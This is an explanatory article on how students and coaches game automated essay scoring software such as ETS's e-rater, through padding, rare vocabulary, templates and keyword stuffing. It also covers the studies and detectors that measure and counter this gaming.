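# Keyword stuffing and other gaming of automated essay and short-answer scoring

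## Machine scoring of written answers and what counts as gaming it

Automated essay scoring uses software to grade essays, usually on a scale such as 1 to 6. Short-answer scoring uses software to grade the content of replies of a few words to a few sentences, regardless of how well they are written. The field began in December 1964, when Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade. Testing agencies now use such software on a very large scale. In spring 2024, Texas used a scoring engine to grade 9.7 million written answers from its state reading and language arts tests, and about 72 percent of them kept the engine's score without a human reading them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024).

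Test takers and their coaches have found ways to raise machine scores without writing better answers. They write longer answers, use rarer words, recite memorised phrases, or list terms that a good answer would probably contain. The last method, called keyword stuffing, inserts words that the grader probably looks for, whether or not they form an answer.

### From human ratings to a formula

Human raters work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a response. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, for example, has scorers give a grade 8 essay 1 to 5 points for the development of its ideas and 1 to 3 for its command of standard English. ETS, the American testing organisation that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, says its raters train by discussing sample responses, scoring a set that experts have already scored, and comparing results. They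 then take a test before they start grading.

Human raters often disagree about the same essay. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) gives several reasons: some raters are consistently harsh, some let one good feature influence their score for the whole essay, and standards drift over time. Education Week (1995) reported that Page and a co-author put the correlation between two judges at only about 0.50 or 0.60, where 1.0 would be perfect. Human rating is also expensive for large tests such as the GRE, whose test takers wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012.

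Most scoring software does not apply the rubric. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* (2019) explains that human raters compare what they read with the scoring rules, while the software uses past human scores to determine which features of a text to count and how much weight to give them.

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* shows the procedure in its simplest form. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 things about each one, among them the number of commas, the number of prepositions and the average length of a word. A standard regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments:

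score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is one of the measurements and each b is its weight. Average word length correlated with the teachers' judgments at 0.51 and essay length at 0.32, while all 30 measurements together reached 0.71. Page also calculated weights from half of the essays and tested them on the other half. In results Page titled "Which One is the Computer?", the computer's grades correlated with those of four human judges about as well as the judges' grades did with one another.

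The program achieved this even though, as Page acknowledged, it "largely ignored order and sequence". Shuffling the words within every sentence leaves most of the 30 measurements unchanged.

### Construct and proxy

In a 1966 article, Page called the quality that a human judge cares about a "trin", from "intrinsic", and the measurable thing that stands in for it a "prox", from "approximation". Aptness of word choice, for example, is a trin. Computers of the time could not measure it, so the prox was the proportion of an essay's words that were not on a list of common words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman of MIT, a long-standing critic of machine scoring, replaces these terms with the more common "construct" and "proxy". The construct is the ability that a test's designers want to measure, such as reasoning in writing or knowledge of a topic. A proxy is a measurable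 quantity, such as average word length, that stands in for part of it.

A proxy can predict ratings of a construct without having any obvious connection to it. In 1966 Page's group had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits. The same 30 measurements, which included commas and word length, predicted the ratings for creativity (a multiple correlation of 0.71) about as well as those for mechanics (0.69). Presumably the students with more original ideas also tended to write more and use longer words, which was enough for the regression to predict their creativity ratings.

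The tendency holds only while people write as those students did. Perelman compares relying on it to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves. The guess is usually fair, but it can be wrong if an interior decorator bought the books by the foot.

### How testers report agreement

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) write in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that when a question was designed for human raters and the software predicts their ratings, agreement between the software's scores and the human ratings is the primary evidence for the software. Testers report this agreement in three main ways. Exact agreement is the percentage of responses on which both scores are identical. Agreement within one point also includes responses on which the scores differ by one point. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the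 gap between the two scores on each response, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It then compares the result with what pairing the same scores at random would give. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, gives a small example. One rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3. The squared gaps are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3. Pairing each of the first rater's scores with each of the second's gives the average squared gap expected by chance, which is 4/3 over nine pairs. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second, or 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, they still disagree on the same essays by the same amount, but kappa rises to 0.78 because the wider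 spread of scores increases the gap expected by chance.

A common rule of thumb is to accept a machine scorer if its kappa reaches 0.70, on the reasoning that it then accounts for roughly half the variance in scores. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), however, states that no single threshold suits every test.

Current engines easily meet the standard for agreement with human scores. Across 16 short-answer questions in Texas, the engine matched the final human score on an average of 87.1 percent of responses in a random sample, while two human readers matched each other on 84.8 percent. Essays are harder to score. On the grade 4 ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, the engine matched the human score exactly only 49.3 percent of the time and was one point off another 40.1 percent of the time, though the kappa was still 0.87.

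### Gaming, preparation and the line between them

Gaming is changing a response to raise its score without improving what the test's designers want to measure. Good preparation improves both the ability and the score. A student who practises planning an argument under a time limit is preparing, and so is one who studies a word list and can then use the words. A student who drops the same words into sentences where they mean nothing is gaming. An odd response is not always gaming, because someone who writes off topic may have misread the question or typed into the wrong box.

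Memorised templates are a borderline case of gaming. A template is several hundred words of polished, all-purpose argument with blanks where the test taker inserts the topic. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, studied templates in the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect people's access to jobs, university places and residency. Some test takers began from a template and then added a good deal of their own writing. Two readings of 4,000 responses agreed on whether a response was templated in 77 percent of cases, but chance alone would produce about 59 percent agreement because both readings labelled about seven in ten responses as templated. The unweighted kappa was 0.446. Raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognised it only after repeatedly seeing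 nearly identical wording.

The strategies fall into five kinds, though a determined test taker will combine them:

- Padding and repetition. The writer adds filler, or the same paragraphs again, and raises every measurement that grows with length.
- Rare vocabulary. Long and unusual words replace plain ones, whether or not they fit.
- Stock phrases. These run from memorised connectives to whole templates. Perelman retells a case from Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.
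- Copied prompt words or keyword lists. The writer returns the question's own language, or strings together likely terms, as students on the online course platform Edgenuity did in 2020.
- Whole nonsense texts. The response has the surface of an essay and no meaning, like the output of BABEL, a program that Perelman and three undergraduates wrote to embarrass essay scorers.

### Four kinds of scorer

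Which of these strategies works depends on the scorer. A feature-based scorer computes a small set of text measurements chosen by its designers and combines them with fixed weights. Page's program was one, and ETS's e-rater, whose measurements include word length and word rarity, is another. Concept matching grades a short answer by checking whether it expresses listed ideas, allowing for paraphrase; the crudest similar methods only search for keywords. A neural scorer is a neural network that developers train on human-scored responses to predict the score directly from the text, without choosing features by hand. A language-model grader is a general language model given written instructions to grade a response, often against a rubric. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), it appeals to testing companies partly because they don't have to design features.

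Real systems mix these approaches. The Texas engine combines measures of writing quality with measures of meaning, and merges the output of two models to produce each score.

### Why agreement does not establish resistance to gaming

The Texas Education Agency documents which responses it left out when it calculated agreement for its scoring engine. It removed every response that either the engine or a human reader had marked with a special code. The engine gives a code and an automatic zero to responses that consist mainly of repeated text and to essays that copy at least 80 percent of their text from the passage or the prompt. It also codes responses with unfamiliar vocabulary and sends them to human experts. Human readers have separate codes for answers that are off topic or lack original writing. The agency's contractor also excluded responses with human codes from the data it used to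 fit the engine.

The agency had a sensible reason, since it wanted to know how well the engine reproduces rubric scores. But this means the 87.1 percent covers only answers that neither the software nor a reader had found suspicious. The agency did check the flagged responses that went to human experts, and the flag for unfamiliar vocabulary proved very reliable. How the engine would score a padded essay that the flag misses is still unknown.

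Putting the flagged responses back would not help much, because blatant gaming is rare in ordinary data. The share of Texas responses with the repeated-text code rounds to 0.0 percent. If 10 responses in a sample of 10,000 are gamed and the scorer gets all of them wrong, exact agreement falls by 0.1 percentage points.

When people are trying to answer the question, a proxy such as length rises and falls with the construct it stands in for. If one scorer measures the quality of an argument and another measures only its length, both will agree with human raters wherever better arguments also run longer. No agreement statistic can separate the two scorers unless the sample includes responses that are long and bad.

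Seton Hall University placed its first-year students with WritePlacer Plus, a commercial test that scores essays from 2 to 12. The vendor reported that the machine's scores came within one point of human scorers' 97 to 99 percent of the time. In *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology*, Edmund Jones, who helped direct the university's writing program, found similar agreement. He and two other readers came within a point of the machine on 136 of 138 essays. Jones then pasted together two essays that had each scored 7, one arguing that taking a second job is a fine choice and the other that it is ruinous. The combined text scored 10. Two other essays that had each scored 7, on topics entirely different from each other, scored 9 when combined, both overall and for focus.

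Jones also found that length accounted for 85 percent of the variance in scores across 221 essays. That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because better writers tend to write more. The pasted essays are stronger evidence, though there were only a handful, because their length went up while their coherence plainly went down.

Agreement is also measured on past answers, and some people write differently once they know a machine is scoring them. The Center for Assessment notes that machine scoring gets worse when the spread of scores among test takers changes. Pearson saw test takers adapt to its template detector. Each new version caught a burst of templated essays, but Samant and colleagues report that the detection rate then fell while online coaches moved their followers to new templates.

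Resistance to gaming therefore has to be tested separately. *Managing What We Can Measure* (Higgins and Heilman, 2014) called it critical to investigate and manage susceptibility to gaming as states put automated scoring to more consequential uses. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, an ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), describes the basic method, which is to score a set of responses, apply a gaming strategy to each, and score them again. The average rise is called the score lift. Ideally, human raters would grade both versions too. Zhang concedes that some of these strategies may also sway people, and a lift that appears in both human and machine scores is not a fault of the machine alone.

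## How e-rater turns an essay into a score

ETS has used e-rater to score essays since 1999. The first version computed more than 60 measurements, or features, and a statistical procedure chose a different handful of them for each essay question. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes its replacement, which computes the same ten features for every essay and combines them in a weighted sum.

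### The ten features

Four of the features are error rates. E-rater counts mistakes in grammar, usage and mechanics, and also faults of style such as overused words and very long sentences. Its grammar checker works from a large collection of edited text and flags pairs of adjacent words or parts of speech that occur much less often than that collection would lead one to expect. The program then turns each count into a rate:

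error rate = log((errors + 1) / number of words)

Adding 1 to the error count makes it possible to take the logarithm when an essay has no errors. It also gives the longer of two error-free essays a lower error rate, as Attali and Burstein point out.

Two features measure structure. A separate program divides the essay into discourse elements: introductory material, a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The organization feature compares these with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. Missing elements lower the feature's value, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The development feature is the average length of the elements, so a long supporting idea counts as well-developed even if it doesn't support the main point.

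Another two features measure word choice. One is based on a published index of how often words occur in English and rises when an essay uses rarer words. The other is the average number of letters per word. By these measures, "egregious" scores higher than "bad" and "myriad" higher than "many". Perelman objects in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that rare, long words are preferred in few if any kinds of English prose.

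The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of training essays, which human raters have already scored. The program gives each word in the new essay a weight:

word weight = (F / MaxF) × log(N / n)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, MaxF is the count for the essay's most frequent word, N is the number of training essays, and n is the number of those that contain the word. A word that appears in every training essay gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. The program calculates similar weights for the pooled training essays at each score level, usually 1 to 6. It then compares the new essay with each pool using a cosine, which is 1 when two texts have the same pattern of word weights and 0 when they share no weighted words. One feature is the score level of the closest match, and the other is the cosine with the top-level pool.

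These two features don't depend on word order, so a bare list of the right nouns would match as well as sentences that used them. That makes the two features the part of e-rater most open to keyword stuffing. But on average they carried only 15 percent of the total weight, and models without them agreed with human raters about as well as models with them.

### The formula and its weights

E-rater first standardizes each feature. It subtracts the average value in the training essays and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The score is then

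score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

where each z is a standardized feature and each w is its share of the total weight. Error rates count in reverse, so that fewer errors raise the score. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as those of a single human rater.

The weights usually come from a regression on human scores, as Page's did, but ETS can also set them by judgement or limit the values the regression can produce. Attali and Burstein tried several approaches on more than 25,000 essays, from sixth-grade classwork to the GMAT business school test and the TOEFL test of English. A single fixed set of weights agreed with human raters about as well as weights fitted separately to each question, so quite different weights can fit human scores almost equally well.

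Writing experts would choose very different weights. In *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (2005), Bennett and Ben-Simon asked two committees of five experts to weight the dimensions of writing that e-rater measures, for two essay questions that 1,255 eighth-grade students had answered. The study used e-rater 2.1, which had twelve features, including the total number of words.

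| Dimension | Experts' first weights (%) | E-rater's weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13–16 | 39–43 |
| Organization and development | 36–38 | 9–14 |
| Topic vocabulary | 26–35 | 6–12 |
| Word complexity | 9–11 | 8–10 |
| Essay length | 4–11 | 30 |

ETS set the 30 percent weight for length by judgement, rather than taking it from the regression, to keep length from dominating the score. This figure was a common default at the time.

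Only one committee saw e-rater's weights before choosing its own, and it raised the weight on length to 19 percent. The other cut that weight to 2 percent, and scores computed with its weights matched human raters' scores considerably less often. Raters may respond to length and correctness more than experts think they should. E-rater may also measure structure and topic too crudely for a heavier weight on them to help. Attali and Burstein's results give some support to the second explanation, because the two topic-vocabulary features varied far more than the others between two essays by the same student.

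### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and merges the ten features into six terms to keep the arithmetic short. A student writes a plain 240-word essay with nine errors. It has an introduction, two main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion, for a total of six discourse elements averaging 40 words each.

The student then replaces many words with longer, rarer ones and adds two memorised paragraphs of 120 words each. The new paragraphs contain no errors and would suit almost any topic. The essay now has 480 words, the same nine errors and ten discourse elements. Eight of those elements count towards organization, as the fourth main point and its support are excluded.

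Suppose human scores average 3.5 and the scaling constant b is 2, so the score is 3.5 + 2 × (weighted sum). The table gives each raw value, followed by its standardized value.

| Term | Weight | Training average (standard deviation) | Plain essay | Altered essay | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from errors: −log((errors + 1) / words) | 0.30 | 3.5 (0.7) | 3.18 → −0.46 | 3.87 → 0.53 | +0.59 |
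| Organization: elements present, out of 8 | 0.25 | 7 (2) | 6 → −0.50 | 8 → 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Development: words per element | 0.15 | 45 (10) | 40 → −0.50 | 48 → 0.30 | +0.24 |
| Word rarity: index | 0.08 | 50 (8) | 48 → −0.25 | 58 → 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Word length: letters | 0.07 | 4.5 (0.4) | 4.3 → −0.50 | 4.9 → 1.00 | +0.21 |
| Topic vocabulary: cosine with top essays | 0.15 | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.16 → −0.50 | −0.15 |

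The weighted sum is −0.393 for the plain essay and 0.404 for the altered one:

plain essay: 3.5 + 2 × (−0.393) = 2.7

altered essay: 3.5 + 2 × 0.404 = 4.3

After rounding, the essay's score rises from 3 to 4. The largest gain comes from the error term, because the same nine errors are now spread over twice as many words. The fancier vocabulary adds only 0.41 points. The topic vocabulary score falls because all-purpose filler contains few of the words that good essays on this question use, but its weight is too small to cancel the other gains.

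### Why the features predict scores, and when they stop

Like Page's measurements, e-rater's features track writing skill as long as students are trying to answer the question. Attali and Burstein measured this relationship using essays from almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12, who had each submitted two essays to Criterion, ETS's writing instruction service. They correlated e-rater's score on one essay with a human score on the other, and corrected for the unreliability of single-essay scores. The corrected correlation was 0.97, which means that e-rater and the human raters were measuring nearly the same thing for those students.

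Memorised filler breaks that link. The formula is a sum, so each feature adds to the score regardless of the values of the others, and no term makes the credit for length depend on whether the text makes sense. The 240 words added in the example raised the error term by 0.59 points, the same as if they had been a good third argument.

Perelman cites a 2012 study by three ETS researchers, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggested that coaching schools there teach students to memorise large chunks of text, which human raters may mark down as somewhat off topic while e-rater gives them high marks for grammar and structure. Perelman mentions another possibility, that e-rater misses errors that native speakers of Mandarin make. Criterion,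 which uses the same technology, finds only about 40 percent of mistakes with "a" and "the".

### The dispute over length

Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a scorer that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write. They say they took great care to make their ten features relatively independent of length, and total word count is not one of them.

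Perelman argues that word count dominates the score anyway. He cites a 2008 study by Attali and Donald Powers of ETS, which found organization and development so closely tied to word count that it could replace them both. Much of this is arithmetic. If organization is the number of discourse elements and development is their average length, their product is the number of words, as 10 × 48 gives 480 in the example. The cap on main points weakens the link only in essays that already have all the expected parts.

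He argues more broadly that length matters so much only because of the kind of test. Using College Board reports, data from his own students at MIT and other sources, he estimates that length accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes to write, about 20 percent when they have an hour, and 10 percent or less when they have 72 hours. In a psychology course where students wrote untimed essays of up to 1,250 words, length accounted for 1.7 percent.

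These figures come from different tests and different students, so time may not explain the whole decline. Word limits also restrict how much length can vary, which lowers the correlation regardless of what graders value. Still, it makes sense that the correlation would fall when students have more time. Almost anyone can fill the pages in three days, but a student with 25 minutes and an unfamiliar topic may run out of things to say, and the word count then reflects something about the student.

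The feature weights also affect how strongly e-rater's scores correlate with essay length. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) gave every feature the same weight and found that the scores were just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length.

Paul Deane, a researcher at ETS, makes the main defence of length in *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views* (2013), published a year after Perelman's article. As Perelman summarises the argument, e-rater measures vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, and writers need all three before they can do the harder parts well. Someone who struggles to get sentences down has little attention left for the argument or the reader, while a student who writes long paragraphs quickly can produce text with little effort. On this view, length is evidence of one part of writing skill, though it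 doesn't measure the argument itself.

Perelman makes two objections to the theory. The first is that much of the evidence comes from studies in which elementary and middle school pupils from middle-class suburbs wrote for 12 or 15 minutes. This does limit the evidence, since GRE test takers are adults applying to graduate school. The second is that most of the later research concerned the effort of spelling and handwriting, while people now write on keyboards with spell checkers. He therefore thinks a timed essay scored by e-rater is partly a typing test. This objection is weaker, because finding words and building sentences takes effort on a keyboard too.

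Deane's argument justifies giving length some weight when students compose their essays on the spot, but not when they recite text, which takes no effort to compose. A finished essay's word count can't be used to tell the two apart. Keystroke logs, which Deane and colleagues studied in later work at ETS, contain much better evidence of fluency because they record each key a student presses and the pauses between letters, words and sentences.

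### What ETS had added by 2016

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list nine scoring features in the 2014 version of e-rater and twelve in the 2016 version. The 2014 list already differed from the one in Attali and Burstein. It included sentence variety and the correct use of prepositions and common word combinations, and it no longer included the two topic-vocabulary features. The 2016 version added three more:

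- Discourse coherence uses transition words and lexical chains, which are runs of related words such as "doctor", "patient" and "hospital" through a text.
- Grammaticality is an overall measure of how grammatical the writing is. It uses a language model and counts of short word sequences, whereas the older features count separate errors.
- Source use measures how well the essay integrates the material that the test taker had to read.

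These features cover more of what a human reader would look for, and a string of unrelated rare words should now score worse on coherence. But they are still proxies, and a student can memorise transition words as easily as long adjectives. Filler that repeats the same few nouns will presumably form good lexical chains. E-rater still combined its features by linear regression, so a high value on one could make up for a low value on another. The 2016 version still gave middling to high scores to computer-generated nonsense, though ETS built a detector to flag it.

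### How ETS uses e-rater now

In 2026 a human still scores the GRE essay alongside e-rater. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* says the company uses the software together with human ratings on high-stakes tests, and acknowledges that e-rater "doesn't have the ability to read". College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (July 2026) also describes a combination of human review and e-rater. Since September 2023, the GRE has had only one essay task, a 30-minute argument on a general issue, according to Open Exam Prep's test-preparation guide *GRE Analytical Writing*.

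ETS also lists the TOEFL's Independent and Integrated writing tasks, but the list still includes a second GRE essay that ETS has since dropped, so the TOEFL entries may be out of date too.

The way ETS combines human and machine scores limits what a test taker can gain by gaming e-rater. Under the rule that Perelman quoted from ETS's website in 2020, the final GRE score is the average of the human score and e-rater's score if the two closely agree. If they don't, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. Suppose a rater gives the altered essay in the example a 3 and e-rater gives it 4.3. If ETS treats that gap as a disagreement, e-rater's score is dropped. With a smaller gap, say 3 against 3.5, the average is 3.25, so the test taker gains a quarter point, half the difference between the scores. The rule doesn't prevent gains from padding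 that also impresses the human rater.

ETS checks separately for copied text. According to its *Understand Scores*, which refers to the 2024–25 test rules, trained analysts review all GRE essays with software that detects similarities between them, and content experts also review them.

ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test* offers immediate scores from e-rater for a fee, with no human score. A student or coach can submit an essay, then a padded version, and see how much the score rises.

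## Essays written by people to raise a machine score

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS invited people to write essays that would fool e-rater, several years before it began scoring GRE essays in 2008. They wanted to know how the program might fail if it were the only scorer on an important test. The 27 writers included linguistics professors, undergraduate and graduate students, and ETS specialists in writing assessment.

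The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including its techniques and the cue words it relied on. The study used four GRE questions, two asking for an opinion on a general issue and two asking for a critique of a short argument. Each writer received two questions and had to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that e-rater would score lower than it deserved. The writers also explained why they expected each essay to work.

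Two trained readers scored the essays using the GRE's normal criteria. They knew the general aims of the study but not what any particular writer was attempting. The researchers treated the average of the two readers' scores as the score an essay deserved and compared e-rater's score with it. The gap shows that e-rater overrated an essay, but not how many points the trick added, because nobody wrote a plain version of each essay for comparison.

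### How far the scores diverged

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of summaries of ETS research, gives the results for all 63 essays. The readers came within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers about 65 percent of the time. The readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82, while e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at 0.42 and 0.37.

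For comparison, the same research team had about 1,700 prospective graduate students write GRE essays in the ordinary way. On those essays, e-rater came within a point of human raters 93 percent of the time, and human raters came within a point of each other 99 percent of the time. On the trick essays, human raters agreed with each other slightly less often, and e-rater agreed with them much less often.

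Over-scoring was easier to produce than under-scoring. The writers predicted that e-rater would score 30 of the essays too high, and they were right about 26. They predicted that it would score 24 too low, and were right about only 10. They made no prediction for the other nine. The table shows how far off e-rater's scores were for the essays the writers predicted correctly.

| Gap between e-rater and the readers' average | Scored too high | Scored too low |
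|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |

Part of the over-scoring may have occurred because the early e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did. If readers give a deliberately terrible essay a 1, a program whose scores cluster around the middle will probably score it higher, whether or not the essay contains a trick. The same tendency should have made excellent essays easy to under-score, but an excellent essay is harder to write than a bad one.

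Clustering can't explain the worst cases, though, because e-rater gave some of those essays a 6, the top score. The National Council of Teachers of English's 2013 position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, describes two kinds of essay that got a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from the readers. One kind repeated whole paragraphs. The other used key phrases from the question but only agreed with it, when the task was to analyse it.

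### The tricks that worked

E-rater overrated repetitive essays the most. Some writers pasted in the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated a single paragraph but slightly reworded the first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled, missed the point or had illogical arguments, but contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

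The writers were targeting the first version of e-rater. Under the later ten-feature formula, copying raises a score less than adding memorised text does. The invented 240-word essay from the worked example scored 2.7. Pasting in a second copy doubles both the errors and the words, so the error rate hardly changes, and neither do the vocabulary measures. If e-rater counts the copied paragraphs as new main points, the organization feature rises and the score reaches about 3.3, which still rounds to 3. Adding the same number of memorised, error-free words to the original essay, along with fancier vocabulary, raised its score to 4.3.

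The essays that e-rater scored too low included some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. A program that relies on cue words such as "therefore" will presumably miss connections between ideas that the writer leaves implicit.

FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a similar test by Zachary VanDerwerker, a Virginia student whose school used an ETS scoring system. He wrote eight paragraphs, and the first repeated one sentence saying he wanted to see whether the program worked. He received a 4, the highest score available. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, and the student's mother was a leading test reformer, but anyone with access to the system could have tried the same thing.

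ETS responded with advisories, which are automatic flags for machine scores that may be unreliable. Later versions of e-rater flagged essays with this kind of repetition and sent them straight to human raters. As ETS prepared to use e-rater on the GRE, it tested a set of flags for repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and too many problems. Together they caught 96 percent of the issue essays and 93 percent of the argument essays that human raters had given a 0. But a 0 means that the essay doesn't address the question, so these figures are little evidence of how well the flags catch a padded essay that deserves a 2 and gets a 4.

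The length check also flagged good essays. It originally applied to essays of more than 800 words, and most of those it flagged had between 800 and 1,000. In that range, 35 percent of the flagged issue essays and 74 percent of the flagged argument essays had earned a 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

### Replacing plain words with rarer ones

Better vocabulary is harder to spot than a paragraph pasted in four times, and a test taker could memorise a personal list of substitutions and apply it to any topic. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this strategy with GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. A program replaced up to 5 percent of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater scored the altered essays. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, 80 to 90 percent of the essays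 kept the same score.

If all the other essays gained one point, the average gain was between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Rounding can hide gains this small. An essay that goes from 3.0 to 3.1 before rounding shows no change, while one that goes from 3.45 to 3.55 gains a whole point. Nearly all the essays could therefore have benefited slightly even if most of their rounded scores stayed the same.

Perelman objects that too few words were replaced, since 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only 10 words. The formula partly supports his objection. If each substitution adds four letters, replacing 5 percent of the words raises the average word length by 0.2 letters, which adds 0.07 points with the weights in the worked example. Replacing 20 percent adds 0.28 points, plus any gain from the word-rarity feature. Because the gain grows with the number of substitutions, a weak result at 5 percent doesn't rule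 out a larger one at 20 percent.

But word length and word rarity carry small weights, so using many long words is unlikely to change an essay's score much without help from length or organisation. A program that substitutes synonyms at random will also sometimes break a common word combination, and e-rater has a feature that rewards correct combinations. A student with a well-chosen list of words could avoid this.

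Perelman's evidence for a larger effect comes from computer-generated essays, which are both very long and full of rare words, so they can't show how much the vocabulary contributed.

### Templates and shell language

Test takers cannot run a nonsense generator in an exam room, as Perelman acknowledges, but they can memorise word lists, ways of padding a sentence, or whole paragraphs. Perelman gives "undoubtedly and indubitably" as an example of the redundant pairs a coach could teach.

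Memorising a complete essay works only if the test taker can guess the question, and large tests draw on too many questions for that. A test taker can instead memorise phrases that organise an argument on any topic, such as an announcement that the writer will give two reasons. Researchers at ETS call these phrases shell language. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, used language-processing software to study shell language as a way of making essays longer. Good writers also use some shell language, so its presence alone doesn't prove that a writer is gaming the score.

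A template goes further and supplies most of the essay. Samant and colleagues reproduce one they found online, which has about 225 words and only four blanks. It begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge", then states a position, gives two supporting points and draws a conclusion. Coaches design such texts to have the usual features of a high-scoring essay: advanced vocabulary, connecting phrases, varied sentences and few errors.

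This template has a few grammatical mistakes, and its argument doesn't make sense on a careful reading. The writer disagrees with whatever opinion goes in the first blank, then spends the rest of the essay praising something the template never connects to that disagreement. A scorer that adds up separate measurements of vocabulary, structure and correctness doesn't measure whether the argument is coherent.

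### Pearson's template detector

Samant and colleagues built a detector to run alongside the scoring engine for the Pearson Test of English. It compares each response with a list of known templates, so staff can add a new template without retraining the detector. They chose this over training a neural network to recognise templated essays because they expected a network to learn the templates in its training data and miss new ones.

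The detector breaks each template into smaller pieces, because test takers mix parts of different ones. It slides a short window along the response and looks for near matches with these pieces and with the wording of the question, judging closeness by the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other. It then calculates six quantities: the number and percentage of words that match no template, that match no part of the question, and that match neither. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these quantities to classify the response.

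Experts labelled 319 responses as having little or no templating, some templating or significant templating. The detector had to pick out only the last group. The researchers trained it on 213 responses and tested it on the other 106, of which 55 were significantly templated. It flagged 32 of those 55, missing 42 percent, and flagged none of the other 51.

Pearson chose this trade-off because a false alarm could deprive an honest test taker of a job or a university place. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 51 responses, the true false-alarm rate could still be 5 percent or so. Pearson therefore checks further samples by hand before it uses a new version. Some of the missed responses contained templates that weren't on the list. Others contained less templated language, and the human labellers had been stricter than the detector.

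The labels are imperfect because each response had only one label and readers often disagree about templated essays. The study measured only detection, so it does not show how much templates raise scores.

After Pearson introduced the detector, forum users and social media influencers told test takers that the algorithm had changed and that the test had "banned templates". They recommended new templates, but online videos also increasingly warned that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score. The videos told test takers to write about the actual question, put more than single words in the blanks and avoid mistakes in what they added. The researchers welcomed this change. Someone who follows all of this advice is partly learning to write in English, though the memorised sentences still inflate their score.

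### Coaching and the scores from mainland China

Templates may also explain why e-rater overrated GRE essays from mainland China. In the 2012 study by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The difference was 0.45 points, or 0.60 standard deviations. Perelman cites the 0.60 but describes it as over half a point. A later ETS study of essays from 2009 and 2010 found the same gap, with averages of 3.41 and 2.96.

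Scores from Taiwan and from a second type of essay support the ETS researchers' suggestion that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise generic text. In the later study, issue essays from Taiwan averaged 2.73 from e-rater and 2.76 from human raters, so speaking Mandarin is probably not the cause of the mainland gap between e-rater and human scores. This also counts against Perelman's suggestion that e-rater overlooks mistakes with "a" and "the" that Mandarin speakers make, because test takers in Taiwan should make them too. The mainland gap was also smaller on argument essays than on issue essays, which fits the coaching explanation because generic text is harder to work into a critique of a specific argument.

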